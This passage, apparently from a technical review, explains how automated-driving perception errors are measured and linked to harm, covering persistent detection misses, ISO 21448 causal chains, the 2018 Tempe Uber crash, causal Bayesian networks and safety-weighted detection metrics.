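Persistence also undermines rules that combine several images. Pai considers a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The system examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The target is to miss no more than two signs in 10,000. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, independently, the system fails about five times in 100,000, which is within the target. With the persistence from the example above, it would fail about eight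 times in 100, roughly 400 times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements, not to verify them. But a network could meet the resulting limit on misses per image and still be far too unreliable.

Persistent misses also make test data less informative. In the Markov example, measuring the miss rate to a given precision takes 17 times as many consecutive frames as independent ones.

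Trackers can make the same mistake. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a distant car in KITTI that the detector loses for three frames. A tracker that starts with a 99.9% probability that the car exists, and assumes independent misses at a rate of 5%, ends up with a probability of only 11%. If it allows for persistent misses, the probability stays at 87.5%. False detections also persist. In one recording, the detector mistakes a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles for a single vehicle, with a score of only about 0.15. In a simplified calculation, a tracker that treats false detections in successive frames as independent gives such a vehicle a 99.8% probability of existing after four frames. With a strong detector, allowing for persistent false detections raised a standard tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6, while allowing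 for persistent misses raised it only from 86.4 to 86.6.

Even a well-designed tracker cannot reliably follow a person through a long gap in detections. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) tested six open-source trackers and one of their own on recordings a robot made among pedestrians on a university campus. After one second without detections, the best tracker had the right person in roughly the right place in 45% of cases. Their own tracker reached 37%, and the other five were below 1%. A version given the true identities and movements reached 87%. Several trackers recognised the person again once detections resumed, but by then the planner had been without a correct position for a second. Pedestrians in a crowd turn and stop more abruptly than cars, so these figures may be pessimistic for driving.

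A developer could try to measure how often dangerous sequences occur, rather than how often single misses do. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception, finds the rate of such sequences difficult to estimate directly and proposes to bound it using single-frame rates. But the relation between these rates depends on conditions. For example, rain may disturb many frames in succession, so an estimate of how persistent misses are would be too low if it came from dry days.

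### Where the uncertainty enters

Czarnecki and Salay try to list everything that can make perception uncertain. They borrow the approach from measurement science, where engineers cannot know the true value of a quantity and therefore identify and assess each source of uncertainty. Their model is a triangle whose corners are the real situation, the sensor data and the concept, such as "pedestrian". They draw it once for development, where people label recorded data and train the model, and once for operation, where the model interprets new data. Seven factors influence the result:

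| Factor | In the case of the woman at dusk | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Is she a pedestrian while still on the kerb? | Disagreement among labellers, expert review |
| Coverage in development | Few recordings show dark coats at dusk | Number of examples per condition |
| Situation | She is far away, or a parked van hides her legs | Distance, occlusion, light, clutter |
| Sensor | Her coat reflects little laser light | Range, resolution, noise |
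| Labels | A labeller overlooked someone like her | Disagreement among labellers |
| Model | Training did not settle how to classify such a shape | Confidence measures at run time |
| Operation | The camera has slipped out of alignment | Share of inputs that differ from the training data |

The factors affect one another. A vague concept, for instance, makes labellers disagree and leaves developers unsure which scenes to collect.

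The list by Abrecht and colleagues, first published in 2023, contains fourteen safety concerns in four groups: the open world, the data, the network itself and its evaluation. It covers the concept, the coverage, the labels and the difference between development and operation in much the same way. It has no separate entries for an unfavourable situation or a weak sensor, but it covers how people build and test networks in far more depth. One concern is leakage, in which almost identical frames from one drive end up in both the training and the test set and inflate the test results. Another is brittleness, where a small change in the image causes a large change in the output. A third is evaluation that gives a distant pedestrian the same weight as one directly ahead.

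In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2025) try to rank such weaknesses by risk. They consider five limitations of networks that process camera images: poor generalisation, slow computation, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They rate each one for severity, exposure and controllability, as ISO 26262 prescribes. The ratings are based on their own judgement, not incident data, and they describe them as subjective and deliberately qualitative. The ratings also depend on differing assumptions about the driver. For implausible outputs, they assume that a driver may regain control, but for manipulated inputs they assume that there is no driver. Assessing a single car would require the same assumption for both, which might change the ranking.

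Developers can already quantify many of the concerns in these three works. They can measure how often labellers disagree, how many test images have near-duplicates in the training set, how many examples they have of each named condition, how long the network takes to respond, and how long its misses last. They can also measure brittleness by how often the output changes under a given disturbance, such as noise or fog, but the figure applies only to the disturbances they tried. Similarly, the measured share of unfamiliar inputs depends on the method that flags them.

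However, none of these numbers is a failure rate. If labellers disagree about 3% of objects, we cannot calculate from that how many pedestrians the car will miss per hour. Czarnecki and Salay left the effect of each factor on perceptual uncertainty for later work, and neither of the two later lists includes it.

Some concerns cannot be measured even partially. These include how complete a definition of "pedestrian" is, how much of a network's internal logic remains unexplained and, most importantly, how many rare situations no one has recorded or imagined. ISO 21448 nevertheless requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable.

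## How does a condition on the road become a perception error and then an accident?

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, describes the path from a condition on the road to an injury as a chain of causes and effects. This lets engineers estimate each link separately instead of waiting for rare accidents, and look for the best place to break the chain.

### From dusk to injury

| Link | Meaning | The woman in the dark coat |
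|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A condition in the scene that activates a weakness | Dusk and a dark coat |
| Functional insufficiency | The weakness itself | The model has not learned to detect people in dark coats at dusk |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the vehicle wrongly does or fails to do | The car does not brake |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A possible collision with whatever is ahead |
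| Hazardous event | The hazard in a scene where it can cause harm | The woman is in the car's lane |
| Harm | Injury to people | The car hits her |

A functional insufficiency can lie in the performance or in the specification. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give the example of an object detector. Its performance is insufficient if it finds too few obstacles. If engineers specified a detection range too short for the roads where the car will drive, the specification is insufficient even if the detector meets it.

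Any step in the chain from road condition to perception error to accident can occur without causing the next. For example, a car that fails to brake on an empty road harms nobody, and a pedestrian in a car's path may jump back onto the kerb.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate conditions that change the sensor data from conditions that decide whether a wrong behaviour causes harm, though some conditions do both. An obstacle's colour changes only the image and road friction changes only the stopping distance, but the obstacle's presence affects both the image and the chance of harm. Rain can also affect both, by degrading the image and making the road slippery. Multiplying an average miss rate by an average chance of injury would then underestimate the risk, because more of the misses would happen on slippery roads, where stopping is harder.

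### Repairing the definitions and the formula

Putze and colleagues found other gaps in ISO 21448 besides its circular definition of "hazardous behaviour". The standard defines "scenario" using the word "situation", which it does not define. It takes its definition of exposure from ISO 26262, where the term covers only failures and so leaves out the cases SOTIF addresses. It also names the "occurrence" of triggering conditions as a factor in the risk, but does not formally define "occurrence".

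Their revised definitions all build on harm, and they define hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Measurement needs a clear definition because two teams that disagree about what counts as hazardous behaviour will report different rates of it for the same car.

The errors in the standard's arithmetic are more serious. An annex shows how to turn a tolerable rate of harm into a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour:

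tolerable rate of harm = R(HB) · P(E | HB) · P(C | E) · P(S | C)

R(HB) is the rate of hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are that the behaviour occurs in a dangerous scene, that nobody averts the harm, and that the injury reaches the severity in question. Suppose the tolerable rate of harm is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, so the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour is 100 times higher, or once per 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours of testing instead of 30 million.

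Putze and colleagues object that the later probabilities leave out conditions they depend on. The severity of a collision, for example, depends on what the car did beforehand. Human drivers often brake before they hit someone, so injury statistics from ordinary traffic would understate the severity of injuries caused by a car that does not brake.

The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. Putze and colleagues show this by extending their example of the ice plates on a truck. In the original case, the car follows too closely. In the added case, a plate is already falling and the car begins the evasive manoeuvre that its developers specified. If there is a vehicle in the next lane, the car's collision avoidance may cut the manoeuvre short, and the plate hits the car. The first case involves a weakness in sensing and the second a weakness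 in planning, and a limit on injuries from ice has to cover both.

Finally, the annex assumes that the three probabilities are known from field data, but they depend on the car. A car that uses motorways more often will spend more time behind trucks, which changes its exposure to falling ice.

The corrected formula adds up all known combinations of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

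P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T)

The formula gives an upper bound because it counts accidents twice when two combinations occur together. The bound holds only if every case of the harm comes from a combination on the list. A triggering condition that nobody has identified adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is, so the formula cannot provide the evidence about unknown scenarios that ISO 21448 also requires. Putze and colleagues do not specify how to estimate the individual probabilities.

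### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its timeline is in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

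| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
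| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash and tracked her until the impact, so a test that counted only missed objects would have recorded a success. However, the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her class, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, which showed her walking steadily across the road. Instead, it treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to travel along that lane.

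The software could have used her movement to predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

When the system finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. After the delay, the software was to brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. It could not, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

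A rough calculation from these speeds and limits shows that a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have been early enough for the SUV to stop. It was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within its limits. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away, and braking immediately within the limits would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour, mainly because the software had to build up its braking slowly. Police estimated that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Braking that hard, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, would have lowered the impact speed to about 14 miles per hour.

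The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so under ISO 21448 this was a SOTIF accident. The unstable classification was an insufficiency of performance. The discarded history and the delay were closer to insufficiencies of specification, since the developers had designed the software to behave that way. The triggering condition is less certain. It was plausibly a person pushing a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road at night, but the timeline does not show which of these features made the classification unstable.

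The condition was not especially rare. A 24-hour count on that stretch of road three months later recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, although a nearby event probably inflated the numbers.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, rather than as a failure of perception. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and weak state oversight. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing it.

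Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot prevent a collision. The company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). Even if that is right, one known case is little evidence of how the software would handle other people it might misclassify.

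### Looking for triggering conditions in advance

Engineers want to find triggering conditions before they cause a crash. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes each condition by its source, the stage of perception it affects, and its effect. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, for example, the source was a white trailer against a bright sky. The affected stage was feature extraction, and the effect was that the camera system failed to detect the trailer.

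To search systematically, the Tongji University researchers built two ontologies, which are structured lists of concepts and their relations. The first lists things a car may meet, from pedestrians to leaves and rain, with properties such as colour, material and shape. The second lists the stages of perception, such as the reflection of a laser pulse or the classification of an object. The analyst pairs each property with each stage and asks how the property's worst plausible value would affect that stage. For instance, a very dark surface reflects so little laser light that a lidar may not register the object.

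The researchers applied the method to an automated road sweeper with one camera and two lidars. From seven sources they derived 87 triggering conditions, and they staged 20 of them on a campus road:

| Result | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Near collision, stopped by the safety driver | 2 |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 |
| Hesitant braking for a pedestrian | 5 |
| Unintended but harmless behaviour | 2 |
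| No effect | 5 |

Water droplets on the lidar caused one of the near collisions. The six wrong classifications included people who were riding a skateboard, squatting at the roadside, or standing with their legs hidden behind traffic barrels. The camera did not recognise these people, but the lidar detected an object and classified it as a static obstacle. The sweeper therefore tried to drive around them instead of stopping, which could be dangerous if they moved. As in Tempe, the system had detected the person but predicted their movement incorrectly.

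Eight of the 20 conditions tested led to risky behaviour, but this 40% is not a failure rate. The researchers chose the conditions because they were typical, and tested them on a slow sweeper that did not combine its camera and lidar data. In the corrected formula, staged tests provide evidence about P(B | T), the chance of hazardous behaviour once the condition is present. Estimating P(T) requires data on how often people squat at the roadside or droplets cover the lidar, which Xing and colleagues rated only on a four-step scale. They also note that engineers still need to define the conditions in measurable terms, such as the number and size of the droplets.

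This kind of search can combine known objects and properties in ways that an expert might overlook, but it will not find a source that is missing from the ontology.

### When errors last

The failure at Tempe came from a sequence of changes in classification, not from any single classification. ISO 21448 has no term for such a sequence. In their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM), Czarnecki and Kuwajima use "hazardous error sequence" for a series of errors over time that leads to hazardous behaviour. They use "hazardous error pattern" for a description of a class of such sequences, such as "at least 19 missed detections in 150 frames".

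To find these patterns, they work backwards from the vehicle's behaviour. Their example is a car that approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Normally it brakes gently, at 1 m/s², and stops five metres short after 15 seconds. Whenever perception loses the vehicle ahead, the car stops braking and speeds up again, to at most its original speed. Once perception finds the vehicle again, the car brakes as hard as it needs to, up to 8 m/s². Czarnecki and Kuwajima then calculate the shortest total interruption that could cause a crash of each severity:

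| Total time without braking | Worst possible result |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 seconds | No collision |
| 1.97 to 2.29 seconds | Collision, severity S0 (no injuries) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 seconds | Severity S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 seconds | Severity S2 |
| More than 3.57 seconds | Severity S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |

The harm an interruption does depends on its timing as well as its length. In one simulated approach, two interruptions totalling four seconds led to an impact at 6 metres per second, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. The figures in the table are for the worst timing, so a real interruption of a given length will often do less harm.

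In this model, a tracker may fill gaps in the detections but never creates new ones. At ten frames per second, missed detections therefore cannot cause a crash unless the detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 frames. The calculation assumes perfect measurement of speed and distance and no reaction delay, so a real car would have less margin.

The limit is also strict because it counts scattered and consecutive misses alike. A detector that misses 10% of frames independently would miss at least 19 of 150 frames in about one in six approaches. Nearly all of those approaches would be harmless, since single misses barely interrupt the braking.

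An analyst can work backwards from an accident only as far as the neural network, because no one can calculate which images will produce 19 misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose dividing road conditions into groups, for example by weather and type of vehicle, and estimating from test recordings how often the pattern occurs in each group.

### Fault trees and their independence assumption

Czarnecki and Kuwajima draw the links between error patterns as a fault tree, a standard tool of safety engineering. The top of the tree is the failure that engineers want to prevent. The events that can cause it are below, joined by gates. At an AND gate, all the events below must occur, and engineers multiply their probabilities. At an OR gate, one event is enough, and if the events are rare, engineers can simply add their probabilities.

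This arithmetic requires the basic events at the bottom of the tree to be independent. Hardware faults such as a worn valve and a broken wire may well be independent, but triggering conditions often are not. Dense traffic hides more pedestrians, and snow tends to come with poor light.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes replacing the tree with a less restricted graph. Each node in a Bayesian network is a variable, such as the weather, with a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes whose arrows point to it. A causal Bayesian network adds the requirement that every arrow run from a cause to its effect, so engineers can calculate what would happen if they changed something.

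### Brighter images, more misses

The simplest example in the paper concerns luminance, the light intensity of an object in a camera image. All its numbers are invented for illustration. The weather affects both the luminance and the detector, and the luminance also affects the detector directly. The first three columns of figures give the miss rate for each combination, and the last two follow from the paper's probabilities:

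| Luminance | Sun (60% of the time) | Rain (30%) | Snow (10%) | Miss rate in the recordings | Miss rate if all images had this luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 3.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.0% | 8.0% | 10.5% | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Within every kind of weather, the detector works best at medium luminance. Across all the recordings, however, bright images have the lowest miss rate, because 82.5% of them show sunny scenes, which are easy for the detector. Weather is a confounder, a common cause of luminance and detector performance that makes high luminance look more helpful than it is.

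The two right-hand columns come from different formulas:

P(miss | high) = Σ P(weather | high) · P(miss | high, weather)

P(miss | do(high)) = Σ P(weather) · P(miss | high, weather)

The first uses the distribution of weather among bright images, while the second uses the overall distribution of weather, because brightening an image does not change the weather. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that someone sets the variable from outside. In the graph, this removes every arrow pointing to that variable.

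Suppose an engineer adds a filter that adjusts the brightness of images before they reach the detector. Based on the correlation, the engineer would shift images towards high brightness, which would raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Based on the causal calculation, the engineer would instead shift images towards medium brightness. A filter that moves 40% of the bright images and 10% of the dark ones to medium lowers the miss rate slightly, to 5.39%.

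### Which condition matters most?

A larger example in the same paper, also with invented data, has a system that combines the results of two sensors. The first sensor misses more objects when they are small or hidden, and the second misses more in dense traffic or at long distances. A fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. The causal network also models how dense traffic and small size each make an object more likely to be hidden.

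According to the paper's probability tables, the combined system misses 1.86 objects in 10,000. If the two sensors' misses were independent, it would miss 1.76, so in this example assuming independence underestimates the miss rate by only about 5%. The assumption has a greater effect on the order in which engineers would address the conditions.

Fault-tree analysts rank events with importance measures. One such measure, Birnbaum importance, is how much the probability of the top failure changes when the probability of a lower event changes slightly. By this measure, occlusion (something hiding the object) ranks third of the four conditions in the fault tree but first in the network. Part of the increase is misleading, because occlusion is more common in dense traffic, which also disturbs the second sensor.

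Another measure, risk reduction worth, divides the current failure probability by the probability without the event. If engineers compare all objects with the unobstructed ones in the data, eliminating occlusion seems to reduce misses by a factor of 2.49. The causal version removes the occlusion but leaves the traffic unchanged, which gives a factor of 1.97. The two versions agree for the other three conditions because no arrow in the graph points to them.

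Gansch and colleagues also separate the ways a condition affects the miss rate. The miss rate in dense traffic is 9.6 times the rate in light traffic. Of that increase, 82% comes through the second sensor alone, 2% comes through occlusion alone, and the rest arises only when both act together. An engineer trying to make the system less sensitive to traffic should therefore start with the second sensor.

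### Who draws the arrows?

Gansch and colleagues prefer that experts draw the graph and that the probabilities be estimated from data. They expect experts to understand causes better than an algorithm that searches for correlations, but they distrust experts' guesses about probabilities because such guesses are prone to bias. They have not yet applied the method to data from a real system, and they do not examine what happens when the experts draw the graph wrongly.

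In the luminance example, if the expert leaves out the weather, the causal formula reduces to the plain correlation, which favors bright images even though brightness makes the detector worse. The same happens if the expert includes the weather but draws the arrow from luminance to weather. The expert cannot detect this second mistake from this kind of data, because a graph that connects all three variables can reproduce any set of observations, whichever way its arrows point. An unrecorded cause is just as hard to notice. For example, a dirty lens could darken the image and also make the detector miss more objects, and correcting for the weather would not remove the lens's influence.

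Developers could settle the question in this case by running the same recordings through the detector at several brightness levels and counting the misses. They should do so anyway, because the example assumes that brightening an image in software has the same effect as more light on the object. That is doubtful, since a filter cannot restore details that the camera never recorded. Developers cannot change the weather or traffic on a real road, so for those they have to rely on staged tests, simulation, or the experts' reasons for each arrow.

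## Which perception errors are dangerous, and how do metrics find them?

The miss rates in Gansch and colleagues' examples and the scores developers usually use to compare detectors count every missed object equally, whether it is a parked car 80 metres away or a child just ahead of the bumper. To measure safety, an engineer first has to separate the errors that could hurt someone from the many that could not.

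### Precision, recall and average precision

To score a detector, a tester compares its boxes with the labelled ones. A box is correct, or a true positive (TP), if it matches a label closely enough. The KITTI benchmark, for example, requires the area that two car boxes share to be at least 70% of the area they cover together. Other boxes are false positives (FP), and labelled objects without a matching box are false negatives (FN). Two ratios summarise the result:

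precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the score threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so testers plot one against the other for every threshold. Average precision is the area under that curve. Suppose an image shows four pedestrians, and the detector's four boxes, from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong and right, so it misses one pedestrian. Each pedestrian it finds adds 0.25 to recall. Precision is 1 when it finds the first and second pedestrians and 3/4 when it finds the third, so the average precision is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or 0.69.

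Benchmarks often calculate average precision for each class of object and take the mean, called mAP. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), named after a dataset of 1,000 street scenes from Boston and Singapore, gives mAP half the weight. The other half depends on how accurately the boxes matched to real objects capture their position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes.

Suppose a scene contains ten objects, and two detectors each find nine of them with no false positives. One misses a parked car 80 metres away, and the other misses a child 12 metres ahead. Both have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.9 and, with all classes pooled, an average precision of 0.9.

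Averaging over classes does not solve the problem, because a miss lowers mAP more in a smaller class, however harmless the miss is. If the scene has eight cars and two pedestrians, a detector that misses one car gets an mAP of 0.94, and a detector that misses one child gets 0.75. With two cars and eight pedestrians, the scores swap, and the detector that misses the child gets the higher score.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) explains that such benchmarks are meant to rank algorithms, not to decide whether one is safe enough. It also points out that any fixed matching rule will sometimes give odd results. If the rule allows two metres between box centres, a box that is 2.1 metres off counts as both a miss and a false detection, though a planner might cope with it, while a box that is 1.9 metres off counts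 as correct, even if the pedestrian it places on the kerb is actually in the lane.

### Errors that change the decision

Oboril and colleagues call an error Type I if it overstates the danger and Type II if it understates it. An error of either type is safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision. A safety-relevant Type I error causes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre, and a safety-relevant Type II error prevents a necessary one. A safety-relevant error is severe if it can cause a collision with serious or fatal injuries.

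To apply this definition, a tester needs a rule for when the planner must act. Oboril and colleagues take it from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. For two vehicles driving in the same direction in one lane, the rear one must keep at least this distance:

d_RSS = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front vehicle brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear vehicle accelerates at rate a during its response time and then brakes at only b_min, the weakest braking it is sure to achieve. The first three terms are the distance the rear vehicle covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front vehicle covers. If the result is negative, the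 required distance is zero.

A Type II error is safety-relevant if the perceived distance exceeds the required one and the real distance falls short of it:

d_per > d_RSS > d_real

For an object that perception misses altogether, the perceived distance is infinite.

Suppose the woman in the dark coat is standing in the lane, and the car approaches at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). We treat her as a stopped vehicle, so v_f is zero. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and assured braking of 5 m/s², the required distance is 6.9 + 0.25 + 22.2, or 29.4 metres.

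| Real distance | Perceived distance | Safety-relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 40 m | Yes: the car does not brake, though it must |
| 25 m | 28 m | No: it brakes in either case |
| 25 m | Not detected | Yes |
| 35 m | Not detected | Not yet: it need not brake at this distance |
| 35 m | 27 m | Yes: it brakes too early (Type I) |

Whether an error counts as safety-relevant depends on the speed and the assumed parameters. At 30 km/h, the required distance is only 13.1 metres, so placing the woman at 40 metres instead of 25 would not count. At 50 km/h with assured braking of 8 m/s², the required distance is 21.0 metres, and the error would not count either. A developer can therefore lower the count by assuming better brakes, so a reported count means little without the parameters used to calculate it.

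The test doesn't need a matching rule, because it doesn't matter whether the wrong distance came from a missed object or a misplaced one.

Oboril and colleagues searched 1.4 hours of Lyft street recordings for severe misses, assuming that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit. They found only three, which lasted 17 of the 25,200 frames in total. Type I errors (ghost objects) mattered less in their motorway data. At 130 km/h, a ghost that makes the car brake hard for one second can cause a severe crash only if the vehicle behind is within 20 metres.

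### Weighting objects by danger

One family of metrics keeps the familiar scores but gives more weight to objects that are close, fast or vulnerable. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a paper first presented in 2020, calculate a score between 0 and 1:

S = w_D·S_D + w_T·S_T

S_D describes detection, S_T describes tracking, and the weights w_D and w_T add up to 1. Each part is the mean of two standard measures, one for missed and false objects and one for how accurately the system places the objects it finds. Three adjustments then lower the score. The first requires boxes to fit more tightly the closer the object is, and the other two penalize late detections and missed objects that the car could hit.

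For the last adjustment, Volk and colleagues predict all movements for slightly longer than the car needs to brake to a stop. If a missed object comes closer than its RSS distance in that time, they estimate the impact speed and multiply the frame's score by 0.9 for an impact with almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death.

In one KITTI frame, with the speeds raised so that a collision would follow, a detector finds five of nine objects and reports no false positives, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. One of the four missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course, so the safety score is 0.

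Volk and colleagues also compared three camera-based detectors on KITTI and on simulated roads:

| Detector | mAP, KITTI | Safety score, KITTI | Recall, motorway | Safety score, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN drops from second place to last, which suggests that many of its misses were dangerous. On the simulated motorway, RRC has a recall of only 4% but gets the best safety score, because it finds the most objects that matter for a collision. All three motorway scores still fall into the lowest of five classes, "insufficient". On a simulated country road, RRC has a recall of 14% but scores 0.79, which counts as "very good". That scene contained only two objects, and one was too far away to matter.

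The factors are the weak point of this approach. Volk and colleagues set the 0.75 and 0.5 by dividing the range into even steps rather than using injury data. A score of 0.79 is therefore not a probability, so an engineer cannot compare it with a permitted failure rate. Volk and colleagues also did not test whether detectors with better scores cause fewer collisions.

### Comparing plans

Planner-centric metrics avoid hand-set weights by running a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measuring how much the plan changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. From the map and the objects of the past two seconds, it predicts where a vehicle will be at each quarter of a second over roughly the next four seconds.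 The prediction is a probability for every cell in a grid of 30-centimetre squares. Their metric, PKL, is the sum of the differences between the two predictions over these moments:

PKL = Σ D_KL( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P · ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical.

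Suppose a child is ahead and the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9 and driving on a probability of 0.1. If the detector misses the child, the probabilities swap, and the divergence is 0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9, or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a distant parked car, the probability of stopping might change from 0.90 to 0.89, and the divergence is then about 0.0005, more than 3,000 times smaller.

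When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, PKL got worse the closer or faster those vehicles were, while NDS stayed about the same. They then chose 75 scenes in which the two metrics ranked two sets of artificial errors in opposite order of danger. In 79% of 730 responses, online workers chose the set that PKL ranked as more dangerous. Some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and in any case lay people's opinions are weak evidence about collisions.

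PKL does not distinguish errors that overstate danger from errors that understate it. If a ghost makes the planner stop on an empty road, the probabilities swap in the other direction, and the divergence is again 1.76. The worst detection that Philion and colleagues found in nuScenes was a ghost that appeared right in front of the car and made a truck seem to be moving backwards. A developer cannot use PKL to set separate limits for missed braking and unnecessary braking.

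### Zones that an object could reach

A third family asks whether the car and the object could collide at all. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate a reachable set for each of them, which is the area it could occupy at a given moment if its acceleration stays within set limits. If the two areas overlap at any time in the next five seconds, the error could matter, and they calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary object at distance R, a car with speed v and reaction time t needs a deceleration of

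v² / (2 · (R − v·t))

For a missed object, the metric is the highest deceleration required at any point while the object goes undetected. A value of 4 m/s² or more counts as critical. With the 0.3-second reaction time that Kaul and colleagues use, a car travelling at 50 km/h must brake at 4.6 m/s² to avoid hitting the woman standing 25 metres ahead. If the car is still at that speed when she is 15 metres away, it must brake at 8.9 m/s², which is close to the limit of most brakes.

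For a ghost, the metric is the average deceleration multiplied by the time the ghost lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose for no reason. One ghost in nuScenes stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. It never required more than gentle braking, but the total speed loss came to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

The researchers applied both metrics to three systems on nuScenes and on a second dataset, Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors stayed below the critical thresholds. The figures for cars in nuScenes count each missed car or ghost once, however many frames it lasted:

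| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | Ghost cars | Total speed lost to ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s |

CenterPoint reports more ghosts than AB3DMOT, but its ghosts would slow the car less in total. BEVFusion reports far fewer ghosts but has the most critical misses. Part of that difference may come from the score threshold, which was 0.1 for all three systems even though that value is stricter for some than for others.

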